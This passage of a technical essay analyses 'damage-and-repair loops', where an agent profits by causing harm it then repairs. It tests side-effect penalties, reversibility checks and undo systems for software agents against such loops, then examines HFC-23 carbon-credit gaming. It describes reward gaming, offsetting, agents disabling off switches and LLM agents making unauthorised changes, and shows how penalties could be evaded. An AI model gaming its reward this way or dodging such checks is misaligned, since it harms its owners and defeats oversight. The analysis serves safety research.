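If the task were cleaning a floor, the starting state would be a dirty floor, and the reset policy would be rewarded for making the floor dirty again. The robot would cause damage and repair it throughout training. This would not necessarily meet the five conditions for a damage-and-repair loop, because the practice may make the robot better at cleaning. But the robot could make a mess every few minutes without the program ever blocking an action as irreversible.

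The program also allows more actions as the reset policy improves. Eysenbach and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the agent can safely explore more of its surroundings once it has learned to return. But a robot rewarded for repairs would be allowed to break more things as it got better at repairing them.

Shaik and Venkataraman later tested this method and several others in a world with a trap whose pull was too strong for a slow-moving agent to escape. When the trap was at its largest, nearly every run of *Leave no Trace* ended inside it. Agents reset after each episode avoided this. When they kept the trap's shape but weakened its pull, none of the methods got stuck. One method, which planned with a learned model of the world, fell into the strong trap while exploring but eventually found a way to cross it at speed.

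Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility from the order of events. They give a neural network two observations from the same run and train it to predict which came first. If a vase is always whole before it is broken, the network can predict the order with confidence, and their method treats the change as irreversible. If the two states appear in either order about equally often, the method treats the change as reversible. It can penalise or block actions that seem irreversible.

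They tested blocking in a world where stepping on grass spoils it permanently. The network first learned from the runs of an agent that moved at random. A second agent then learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass during training, although it learned more slowly than an agent without the restriction. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player can get a box permanently stuck, an agent with the penalty learned to solve all 1,000 test levels. If the required level of reversibility is too low, the program fails to detect irreversible actions, and if it is too high, the agent may not be able to learn the task.

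A damage-and-repair loop would look harmless to this kind of network. In a record of the loop, clean comes before dirty about as often as dirty comes before clean, so the estimated reversibility of dirtying is about 0.5. In the grass experiment, the program blocked only actions with an estimate below 0.2. By contrast, if an honest agent's object always starts dirty and stays clean once cleaned, dirty always comes first in the record, and the program may classify cleaning as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues recognise the risk of learning one agent's habits instead of how the world works, and try to reduce it by using agents whose behaviour changes during training and stays partly random.

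Shaik and Venkataraman identify another weakness. Once an object has fallen out of reach and come to rest, successive observations are identical, so the network can't distinguish a permanent loss from an object lying still. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the network uses only events close together in time, so it can fail to detect that a change is reversible if the repair takes longer. It proposes a running estimate of how often the agent gets back to earlier states, and an operation that returns the agent to one of them. Neither addition would make the loop look less reversible, because the agent gets back to the clean state every time.

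### Undo for software agents

Recent work on undoing actions concerns language models that use software tools, for example to edit files, send messages or place orders. Files are easier to restore than vases, because a program can copy them before it changes anything. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The user can restore it without another person's help.
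- No outsider has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

Their system uses these requirements to decide when an agent needs approval. By default, a person must approve any action that the user can't reverse exactly, while existing permissions still apply to the rest. If those permissions allow an agent to edit a private file that the system has copied, the agent could corrupt and restore the file a hundred times without needing approval. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility is no substitute for judging how serious an action is or whether the user has authorised it.

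A program that can't restore the earlier state may be able to compensate for the change, for example by refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that plan for recovery. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of what the system has done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a third system, Planarian, depends on compensating actions being available and succeeding. The paper also warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat something it has already done in the outside world, which led to a double payment in one demonstration.

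Most systems for software agents can't undo their changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found some way of undoing changes in only 27 of 435 works. These methods include reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished job and, most rarely, undoing an effect on the outside world. The survey explains that an agent can trace and undo the consequences of an action only if it made a suitable record when it acted.

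Undoing everything can destroy that record. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent's entire long-term memory to an earlier version but does not try to reverse effects on outside services. If the memory held the only record of what the agent had broken, the rollback would erase the record and leave the damage. The agent in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) instead returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, and *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent and its surroundings but keeps a memory of previous attempts.

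These memories are meant to help the agent do better on its next attempt. A count of past damage would have to survive in the same way, and the designer would have to store it where the agent could not reset it. Otherwise an agent rewarded for each successful repair could break a file, restore everything including the count, and start again with no damage recorded.

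## Penalties for departing from a baseline state

A penalty on irreversible change has no effect on the loop, because the agent can always clean up its own mess. A broader kind of penalty compares the world with some other condition it might have been in, the *baseline state*, and deducts points for the difference even if the agent could undo it. In their 2018 paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward for a step as

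$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state at the same moment, and d measures how far apart the two states are. The designer chooses the weight β (beta), so the penalty need not prevent every departure from the baseline. With a moderate β, a robot will walk round a vase rather than break it to save a few steps, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

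### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the condition of the world when the agent began.
- The *never-acted* baseline is the condition the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The *stepwise* baseline is the condition the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action.

Suppose the object in the running example starts clean, and the agent dirties it and then waits. The object is clean in both the starting state and the never-acted baseline, so under either one the agent loses points at every step while the object stays dirty. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses points only for the step in which it dirtied the object, because after that the object would be dirty even if the agent skipped its latest action.

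The starting state and the never-acted baseline differ only if something besides the agent changes the world. If dust would have settled on the object by now, the object is clean in the starting state but dusty in the never-acted baseline.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls off the end, it would have fallen even if the robot had skipped its last action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts of what happens if the robot does nothing further, one starting after it takes an action and one starting after it skips that action. The vase breaks only in the forecast where the robot put it on the belt, so the robot loses points as soon as it does so.

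The definition of "doing nothing" also matters. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will soon crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot driver compared with this baseline would lose no points for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Three measures of deviation

The simplest measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(s; s′), where R is the reachability of the baseline state from the current state. As with the penalty on irreversible change, breaking more vases doesn't increase the penalty once the baseline can't be reached.

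*Relative reachability* averages over every state the world could be in:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

A state adds to the total only if it is harder to reach from the present state than from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues consider a room with two vases, which has four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach: the one with both vases whole and the one with only the other vase broken. The deviation is then 1/2 without discounting. Breaking both vases puts three states out of reach and raises the deviation to 3/4, whereas unreachability is 1 in both cases.

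Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose *attainable utility*, which measures what the agent could earn if somebody gave it a different job. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the measure averages the change in the best return available under each:

$$d_{AU}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{i} \big|V_i(s') - V_i(s)\big|$$

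Here $V_i$ is the best return the agent could get from a state under auxiliary reward $i$. The reasoning is that breaking a vase interferes with every goal involving vases, probably including the one the designer should have specified. The measure counts gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch can earn more under nearly every auxiliary reward than one about to shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch.

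In the running example, the agent can get from dirty to clean in one step, so with $\gamma_r$ = 0.99 unreachability is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Relative reachability gives half of that, because only one of the two states has become harder to reach. If attainable utility uses a single auxiliary reward of 1 point per clean step, the agent could earn 100 points from a clean object and 99 from a dirty one. Turner and colleagues divide the difference by what the agent could earn after doing nothing, which again gives 0.01.

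All three measures treat cleaning a dirty object and dirtying a clean one as changes of the same size (to within rounding for attainable utility), and none of them marks either change as an improvement.

### Saving the vase and putting it back

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines and measures on small grids. In one, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving, and an episode lasts 20 steps. They trained a simple learning program for 10,000 episodes, tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300, and kept whichever gave the best behaviour over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is a broken vase.

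Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With the never-acted baseline and either discounted unreachability or relative reachability, it scored 0. It took the vase off the belt, collected the 50 points and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent loses points for it at every step. Putting the vase back ends the deductions, and the agent keeps the 50 points. This is called *offsetting*, and none of the eight values of β prevented it.

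Every measure passed with the stepwise baseline, because the agent loses points for the rescue only once, in the step that earns it the 50 points, and the rescued vase is part of the baseline after that. Undiscounted measures that count only losses passed even with the never-acted baseline. The agent can still put a rescued vase back, so the rescue removes no options and leads to no deduction that the agent could escape.

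This agent does the useful thing, collects the reward, then undoes its work and stops. In a damage-and-repair loop, the agent does the damage first and gets the reward for undoing it. The agent on the grid puts the vase back because of the penalty and would have no reason to do so if β were zero, while the agent in the running example dirties the object because cleaning it earns a point. Offsetting alone doesn't meet the five conditions for a loop, because nobody repairs the vase afterwards.

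When an agent repeatedly cleans and dirties an object, it is both undoing repairs and repairing damage, whichever it did first. A penalty that makes undoing profitable can therefore add to the incentive for the loop. It can also cause damage by itself. Suppose the object starts dirty and the agent can earn only one cleaning reward, so the reward alone gives it no reason to dirty the object again. Under an unreachability penalty with the never-acted baseline, cleaning the object and leaving it clean returns 1 − 0.1β, because the clean object deviates from the baseline at every step. Cleaning it and then dirtying it returns 1 − 0.01β, which is higher for any positive β.

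### The sushi and the box

The never-acted baseline exists because using the starting state as the baseline causes a different problem. In another grid, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can knock the sushi off the belt on the way without taking any extra steps. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility did so and scored 0. Once the person has eaten the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach, so the agent avoids a penalty by stopping the person from eating it, which is called *interference*. With the never-acted and stepwise baselines, the person also eats the sushi in the state used for comparison, so the agent has no penalty to avoid, and agents scored close to 1 with every measure.

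The unreachability penalty did not cause interference even with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the agent can't get back to that state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

In the box environment described earlier, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move. Unreachability failed with all three baselines because it counts both pushing the box to the right and pushing it into the corner as irreversible, and deducts the same amount for each. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalized pushing the box into the corner more, and passed.

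The table shows which tests each combination failed when Krakovna and colleagues used discounting.

| | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | box | vase, box | box |
| Relative reachability | sushi | vase | none |
| Attainable utility | sushi | vase (mostly) | none |

A version of attainable utility that counts only losses avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues thought was probably due to incomplete learning. They also rank undiscounted relative reachability with the never-acted baseline among the best combinations. In the running example, that combination never deducts anything.

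Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline, and their tests show a similar pattern. Their agents mostly planned nine steps ahead on five small grids. Those with the never-acted baseline put the rescued vase back, and the one with the starting-state baseline stopped a moving pallet it should have left alone. Agents whose penalty counted only losses disabled their off switch. All these grids are tiny and each tests for one kind of mistake, so they show that an incentive exists but not how strong it would be elsewhere.

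### How large the penalty has to be

None of these grids rewards an agent for repairing damage that it could cause itself, so the effect on the loop has to come from calculation. Let each cleaning earn 1 point, with γ = 0.9 and $\gamma_r$ = 0.99, and let unreachability be the measure, so that clean and dirty are 0.01 apart. (With relative reachability, every value of β below would double.)

Take a clean start and either the starting-state or the never-acted baseline, which are the same here because nothing else changes the object. Each round of the loop leaves the object dirty for one step, which costs 0.01β, and then earns a point that is worth 0.9. The whole loop returns

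$$\frac{0.9 - 0.01\beta}{1 - 0.81}$$

so β has to exceed 90 to stop it.

If the object starts dirty, a clean object is the deviation. An agent that cleans it once and stops loses 0.01β at every step from then on, for a return of 1 − 0.1β. An agent in the loop loses 0.01β only on the steps that end with the object clean, and earns a point each time:

$$\frac{1 - 0.01\beta}{1 - 0.81}$$

The loop therefore earns more reward and incurs smaller deductions. At every β below 100, it beats cleaning once and stopping, and above 100 the agent cleans nothing. At β = 50, the loop returns 2.63, doing nothing returns 0, and cleaning once and stopping returns −4.

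In a dusty room, an object that starts clean would eventually get dusty even if the agent never touched it. The never-acted baseline is then dirty, and the agent is in the same position as if the object had started dirty. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues add that chance events make the baseline hard to define. If a visitor has a one-in-ten chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should be judged against what this particular visitor was going to do, not an average over all possible visits. They say it is unclear how to calculate this outside a simulator.

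With the stepwise baseline, dirtying and cleaning each cost 0.01β, whatever the object's starting state. One round from clean to dirty and back is worth

$$-0.01\beta + 0.9(1 - 0.01\beta) = 0.9 - 0.019\beta$$

which is positive only while β is below about 47. Cleaning a dirty object is worth 1 − 0.01β, which is positive up to 100. Between those values, the agent cleans what is dirty and leaves it clean.

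| Baseline | Object starts | The loop pays if | Cleaning once beats doing nothing if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state or never acted | clean | β < 90 | nothing to clean |
| Starting state or never acted | dirty | β < 100 | β < 10 |
| Stepwise | clean | β < 47 | nothing to clean |
| Stepwise | dirty | β < 47 | β < 100 |

These thresholds rise in proportion to the reward. If cleaning earned 50 points, as rescuing the vase did, the stepwise baseline would need a β between about 2,370 and 5,000. The largest β in the 2018 experiments was 300, so the weights that were enough for the vase, sushi and box tests would not have stopped a loop with rewards of that size.

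### One weight for several jobs

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for washing a mug and 3 for cleaning a carpet, and each takes one step. With the stepwise baseline, β must be above 142 to stop the robot from dirtying the carpet and below 100 for it to wash the mug, so no value of β achieves both.

In general, a job that earns w points needs a β between about 47w and 100w. One β can work for two jobs only if the larger reward is less than about 2.11 times the smaller. This factor is 1.9/0.9, or (1 + γ)/γ, and it approaches 2 as the agent becomes more patient. Changing $\gamma_r$ doesn't help, because it moves both ends of the range together. Turner and colleagues similarly prove that, with attainable utility, a designer who multiplies the task reward by some number must multiply the penalty weight by the same number to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged. A designer could give each job its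 own weight, but would then have to list the jobs and the damage that goes with each, and a general penalty was attractive because it required no such list.

This also affects how designers might choose the penalty's weight, β. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can start with a strict penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works well for a single job with the stepwise baseline, since honest cleaning begins just below 100 and the loop only at 47. It goes wrong with the mug and the carpet. As β falls, the robot starts cleaning the carpet at 300, dirtying it on purpose at 142, and washing the mug only at 100.

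In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the highest penalty weight that still let an agent with exactly calculated values collect the full reward for its task. This rule is reasonable for a task like reaching a goal. But with an event reward and a clean start, only the loop of breaking and repairing can earn the full reward of 4.74, so the rule would select a weight that lets the loop continue.

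Penalising only losses could remove the upper limit on β. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty that averages only the decreases in value that an action causes. If the values all favour a clean object, and dirtying it still counts as a deviation of 0.01, cleaning adds no penalty. Any β above 90 then stops the loop, and no β discourages honest cleaning, so one large β works for both the mug and the carpet. But somebody has to supply values that favour clean over dirty. With random auxiliary rewards, about half would favour dirt, so cleaning would be penalised too. Ignoring gains also removes the protection for the off switch that comes from counting them.

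### Undoing that the owner wants

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because whatever the agent changes, whether it rescues a vase or causes a spill, becomes part of the baseline one step later. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued that this also prevents desirable offsetting. In their example, an agent opens the door of a house to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and forecasts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With the never-acted baseline, the vase is intact, so the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door.

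Closing the door is offsetting, and in this case the owner wants it. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish desirable from undesirable offsetting by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, which is only a means of getting to the shop, but not the rescue of the vase from the belt, which is the task itself. They recommend the never-acted baseline and suggest using the task reward to protect the result. A reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact, and 0 otherwise, would remove the incentive to put it back on the belt.

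This holds in the running example with a state reward, the never-acted baseline and a dirty start. Keeping the object clean returns 10 − 0.1β and the loop returns about half as much, so the agent cleans the object and leaves it clean at every β below 100. But a state reward already makes the loop unprofitable without any penalty, so the penalty is useful only for discouraging other damage, such as the robot knocking over a vase on its way to the sink.

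The open door also matters for a robot with an event reward. Suppose the robot can prop a door open, after which visitors dirty a clean object one time in four. Without a penalty, this strategy returned 2.25. At β = 50, the stepwise baseline stops the direct loop, but propping the door open still gives a slight net gain. The robot loses at most about 1 point for opening the door, since it could close the door and clean the object in two steps. Each cleaning still yields at least 0.5 after its own deduction, so the cleanings total at least 1.12. The robot is penalized only once for the door, while visitors keep dirtying the object for it to clean.

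The 2020 method adds a reward for being able to carry out a random future task, such as putting flowers in a vase. To avoid interference, it compares the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far, and gives no credit for future tasks that the idle agent could not have completed. In worlds without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the never-acted baseline, so it has the same problem when the reward is for an event and the starting state is dirty.

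The table gives the average number of times per episode that each agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect. In this version of the vase test, the vase stands on the shortest path to a goal. In the coin tests, the agent collects two or three coins and may get boxes permanently stuck on the way.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
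| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the largest grid, and the neural network that replaced it avoided side effects less reliably. Adding the baseline removed nearly all the interference but did not affect the side effects. These grids don't include the rescue from the belt, so the proposal to prevent offsetting with a state reward is supported only by argument.

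### Larger environments

Calculating the reachability of every state from every other is feasible only in very small worlds. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones, with fragile green patterns nearby. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds like this one.

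A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) got attainable utility to work there with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then learned to earn this reward, and finally trained on the real task with a penalty for changing how much of the reward it could attain.

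The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

An agent that lost points for every cell that differed from the starting state caused few side effects in the three static tasks but earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing, it usually earned no reward, as expected with a starting-state baseline in a world that changes by itself.

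The results are encouraging for ordinary side effects, but they have limits. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on their training levels, and performance varied with the random selection of levels. The agent's behavior was also sensitive to the penalty's weight. The default weight rose to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

The tests also could not have detected a damage-and-repair loop. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had not been there. An agent that destroyed a green pattern and rebuilt it exactly before the end would get a perfect score.

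The penalty would have been small as well. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can make a change in one step and reverse it in one step, the best return under any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 changes by at most 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99, that return can be as high as 100. They consider this an advantage because their agent could push crates and put them back for little penalty, and it earned more than the agent that lost points for every changed cell. A robot that earns points for putting crates back would likewise incur little penalty for repeatedly moving them and putting them back.

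### Work from 2025 and 2026

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which attempts to train networks to preserve care for others, objects that attainable utility and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. This is a serious problem when the agent is good at repairs. A robot that can remove a stain in one step keeps nearly all its options when it makes one, even if the owner couldn't remove the stain at all.

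Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, say that attainable utility offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight. They adjust the weight during use, raising it after an observed harm and lowering it after safe actions.

Other recent work checks the agent's actions instead of comparing states. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specified which changes each request authorised. The model made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The check uses the record of actions, so it still counts an unauthorised change that the model later reverses, which a comparison of final states would miss. But it records each distinct change only once, so a hundred identical rounds of damage and repair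 would look the same as one. If the request authorised both the damaging edit and the repair, neither would count.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small language models on tools that declare whether their effects can be undone. An agent must ask before doing anything destructive, but before a change it can correct later, it only has to read the current state. A model could therefore move a meeting and move it back repeatedly without breaking the rules. Their system also has an optimiser that finds unnecessary calls by replaying a run without them and checking that the final state is the same, and it would identify both moves as waste. They used unnecessary calls as examples of what a model should not do, but training on these examples added nothing to training on good behaviour alone. The models became much more efficient even with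 unfamiliar tools, but their caution about destructive actions carried over only partly to those tools.

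## Payments for destroying industrial waste gases

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, chemical companies could earn an event reward for destroying a greenhouse gas they had produced. The gas, HFC-23, is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics. Factories in developing countries commonly let HFC-23 escape, because burning it costs money and earns nothing. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave them a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Industrialised countries could count these credits towards their own emissions targets.

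The proxy reward is the number of credits and the true objective is lower emissions worldwide. A factory that makes extra HFC-23 and then burns it releases very little, since an incinerator can destroy more than 99.9% of the gas. The harm comes when another country uses the credit to emit a tonne it would otherwise have had to cut. Making extra HCFC-22 to get the waste does further harm, because HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer and is a greenhouse gas.

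### What a tonne of waste was worth

UNFCCC's *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011), a technical paper by the UN climate convention's secretariat, gives the costs of destroying HFC-23. An incinerator cost $2–8 million to build and $189,000–350,000 a year to run. Destruction cost about $0.20–0.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while a credit might sell for $16. Because a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a factory could spend $5,850 on destroying it and sell the credits for $187,200.

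A plant's *waste rate* is the weight of HFC-23 it produces as a percentage of the weight of HCFC-22. It is usually between 1.4% and 4%, depending partly on how the operator runs the process. If the rate is 3% and destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earns 10,000 credits after transaction costs, each tonne of HCFC-22 produced brings in 300 credits, or $3,000 at $10 each. The tonne of HCFC-22 itself might sell for only $1,000.

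An operator could therefore gain by making more HCFC-22 or by letting the waste rate rise. Raising the rate from 2% to 3% adds 100 credits, worth $1,000, and about $60 in destruction costs for each tonne of HCFC-22. The CDM Meth Panel, which advises the CDM's board on how to calculate credits, points out in its *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* that a plant with a lower waste rate loses less fluorine, which is an ordinary reason to keep waste low. But the extra 10 kilograms of waste would have been worth only about $10–40 as HCFC-22, far less than the break-even amount.

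The regulators had foreseen all of this. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, had warned that companies might build HCFC-22 plants just to earn credits. The CDM's rules admitted only existing plants and capped their credits in two ways. The HCFC-22 output counted for credits could not exceed the plant's highest annual output in recent years up to 2004. The waste rate used to calculate credits could not exceed 3% or the plant's lowest annual rate in that period, whichever was lower.

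### Waste rates with and without credits

Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) used data from the registered projects to test whether these caps worked. He found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it, and that the CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group then called CDM Watch, gave more detailed figures in its request for new rules, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010). The request covers 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports, in which the plants stated how much of each gas they had produced.

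One plant in China and one in Mexico each used up their yearly production quota early and then went through a monitoring period in which they could earn no credits, whatever their waste rates. Both plants' waste rates fell well below their caps. The Chinese plant averaged 1.1% over five months, although its lowest annual rate before the scheme had been 1.64%. According to the CDM Meth Panel, the Chinese plant's HCFC-22 output was in the normal range at the time, so an unusual production level did not cause the drop.

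This compares the same plants with and without payment, so it directly tests whether the damage would stop if the repair earned nothing. But the test is small, with one period without payment at each of two plants.

The other plants' records fit the same explanation less directly. Before the scheme, annual waste rates ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% and often varied from year to year at the same plant. Once credits were available, eleven plants held their rates steady at or just above their caps. Another plant's rate started below its cap and then exceeded it in every later report. The rates at three plants moved above and below their caps, as if nobody were managing them to earn credits.

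Production also followed the crediting calendar. One plant made 15–20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its quota, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. The CDM Meth Panel found that twelve plants stopped at their production cap, six exceeded it and two stayed below it.

One estimate suggests that a high waste rate doesn't require a payment. Carbon Market Watch, citing Montzka and colleagues, gives a rate of 3.7% for 2006 to 2008 at plants outside the scheme, higher than the 3.2% that plants in the scheme had averaged before they earned credits. But the 3.7% was calculated by subtracting industrialised countries' reported emissions from a global total inferred from atmospheric measurements, then dividing the remainder by the HCFC-22 production of plants outside the scheme. An error in any of these quantities affects the result. The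 comparison is also between different plants, whereas the periods without credits allow each plant to be compared with itself.

### The regulators' reply

The CDM's advisory Methodology Panel reviewed the allegations and reported in November 2010. According to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, the allegations were "correct for the specific instance" but did not describe all the plants, some of which behaved in the opposite way. The panel agreed that credits strongly discouraged operators from reducing waste below the cap. It doubted that companies were making HCFC-22 mainly for the waste, since demand for HCFC-22 far exceeded the production eligible for credits.

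The panel also offered innocent explanations. Plants might stop at the cap because they scheduled annual maintenance for that time of year. Some plants also seemed to destroy HFC-23 without receiving credit, which would make up for some of the excess credits elsewhere. The panel drew on operators' answers to its questions, though the summary does not set them out separately. It declined to judge the operators' conduct because that was outside its remit, but it recommended changing the rules. The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the existing rules. EIA (2010), a campaign group's response, accused the Bank of dismissing the evidence.

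The monitoring reports record quantities, so they don't show whether an operator raised the waste rate on purpose or stopped trying to lower it. Either could be part of a damage-and-repair loop, since the definition includes damage that the agent allows. The panel also mentions that the rules didn't stop operators from measuring the waste several times and reporting whichever figure suited them. Such selective reporting could also explain why reported rates fell when there were no credits to earn, and in that case the extra gas never existed. CDM Watch (2011) states that operators ran their plants "intentionally" to maximise credits, which these records can't establish. Schneider concludes more cautiously that the claimed reductions "may partly not be real".

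### Russian plants without caps

Some plants earned credits without caps under Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) describes a study in which Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared the waste of four Russian plants before and after they began to earn credits. The plants burned HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more potent greenhouse gas. Safeguards against excess waste had been removed from the rules for three of the plants and had never applied to the fourth. At one plant, the waste rate for SF6 rose from a historical 2% to 16.9%. Together the four plants earned 54 million credits.

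The timing supports a link with the safeguards. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three projects removed the safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then increased gas production to unprecedented levels. Growing demand poorly explains the increase, because at least two plants produced more waste without a matching rise in their main product, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). An eightfold rise is also harder to explain by a choice of favourable readings. The Russian evidence on whether payment raised waste is therefore stronger than the CDM evidence, although it comes from only four plants and the safeguards were not removed at random.

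It still doesn't prove what the managers intended. Carbon Pulse quotes Schneider as saying that *if* a company produced more gas only to destroy it for credits, it would be damaging the climate for profit. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* leaves out that condition.

As Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) explain in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every Joint Implementation credit it issued, so excess credits should have forced it to cut emissions elsewhere. But this requirement fell on the Russian state rather than the factory, and the state lost very little by cancelling allowances because it had far more than it needed after Russian industry shrank following the Soviet collapse. The Russian government also both approved the projects and issued the credits.

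Not every payment for destroying a waste gas went wrong in this way. Of the six largest project types that Kollmuss and colleagues examined, only the removal of nitrous oxide from the waste gas of nitric acid plants produced credits that were generally sound.

### Caps, bans and direct funding

The CDM's two original caps resemble the baselines used in reinforcement learning, because they compare a plant with its own past. Like a starting-state baseline, the production cap goes out of date as the world changes. Governments had agreed to phase out most uses of HCFC-22, so demand could fall below the old production levels while plants kept earning credits up to those levels. Carbon Market Watch warned that a plant might then make HCFC-22 that nobody wanted and release it. An operator who expects such a rule can also inflate the baseline. Fourteen of the 19 plants had their highest output in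 the last year of the reference period, although the panel noted that growing demand could also explain this.

The cap on the waste rate works differently. The table shows the credits a plant earns for every 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 it produces if it destroys all its HFC-23.

| Actual waste rate | No cap | Cap of 1.64% | Cap of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 129,000 | 129,000 | 23,000 |
| 1.64% | 192,000 | 192,000 | 23,000 |
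| 3% | 351,000 | 192,000 | 23,000 |

A cap of 1.64% removes the reward for any waste above that level, but a plant that cuts its rate from 1.64% to 1.1% still gives up about $1 million in credits at $16 each. Consistent with this, waste rates under the CDM tended to settle near the caps, while one in Russia, under the other scheme, rose to several times its old level.

Carbon Market Watch proposed the cap of 0.2%, which is far below any rate the industry had achieved. Waste above the cap would earn nothing and cost money to burn. At a waste rate of 3%, a plant would have to destroy 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for every tonne credited. At running costs of $0.08 per tonne, destruction would cost $1.20 per credit, so it would still be profitable at the prices of $10–30 that the group considered. The number of credits would depend on how much HCFC-22 the plant made and no longer on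 how much waste came with it, so a smaller incentive to make unwanted HCFC-22 would remain.

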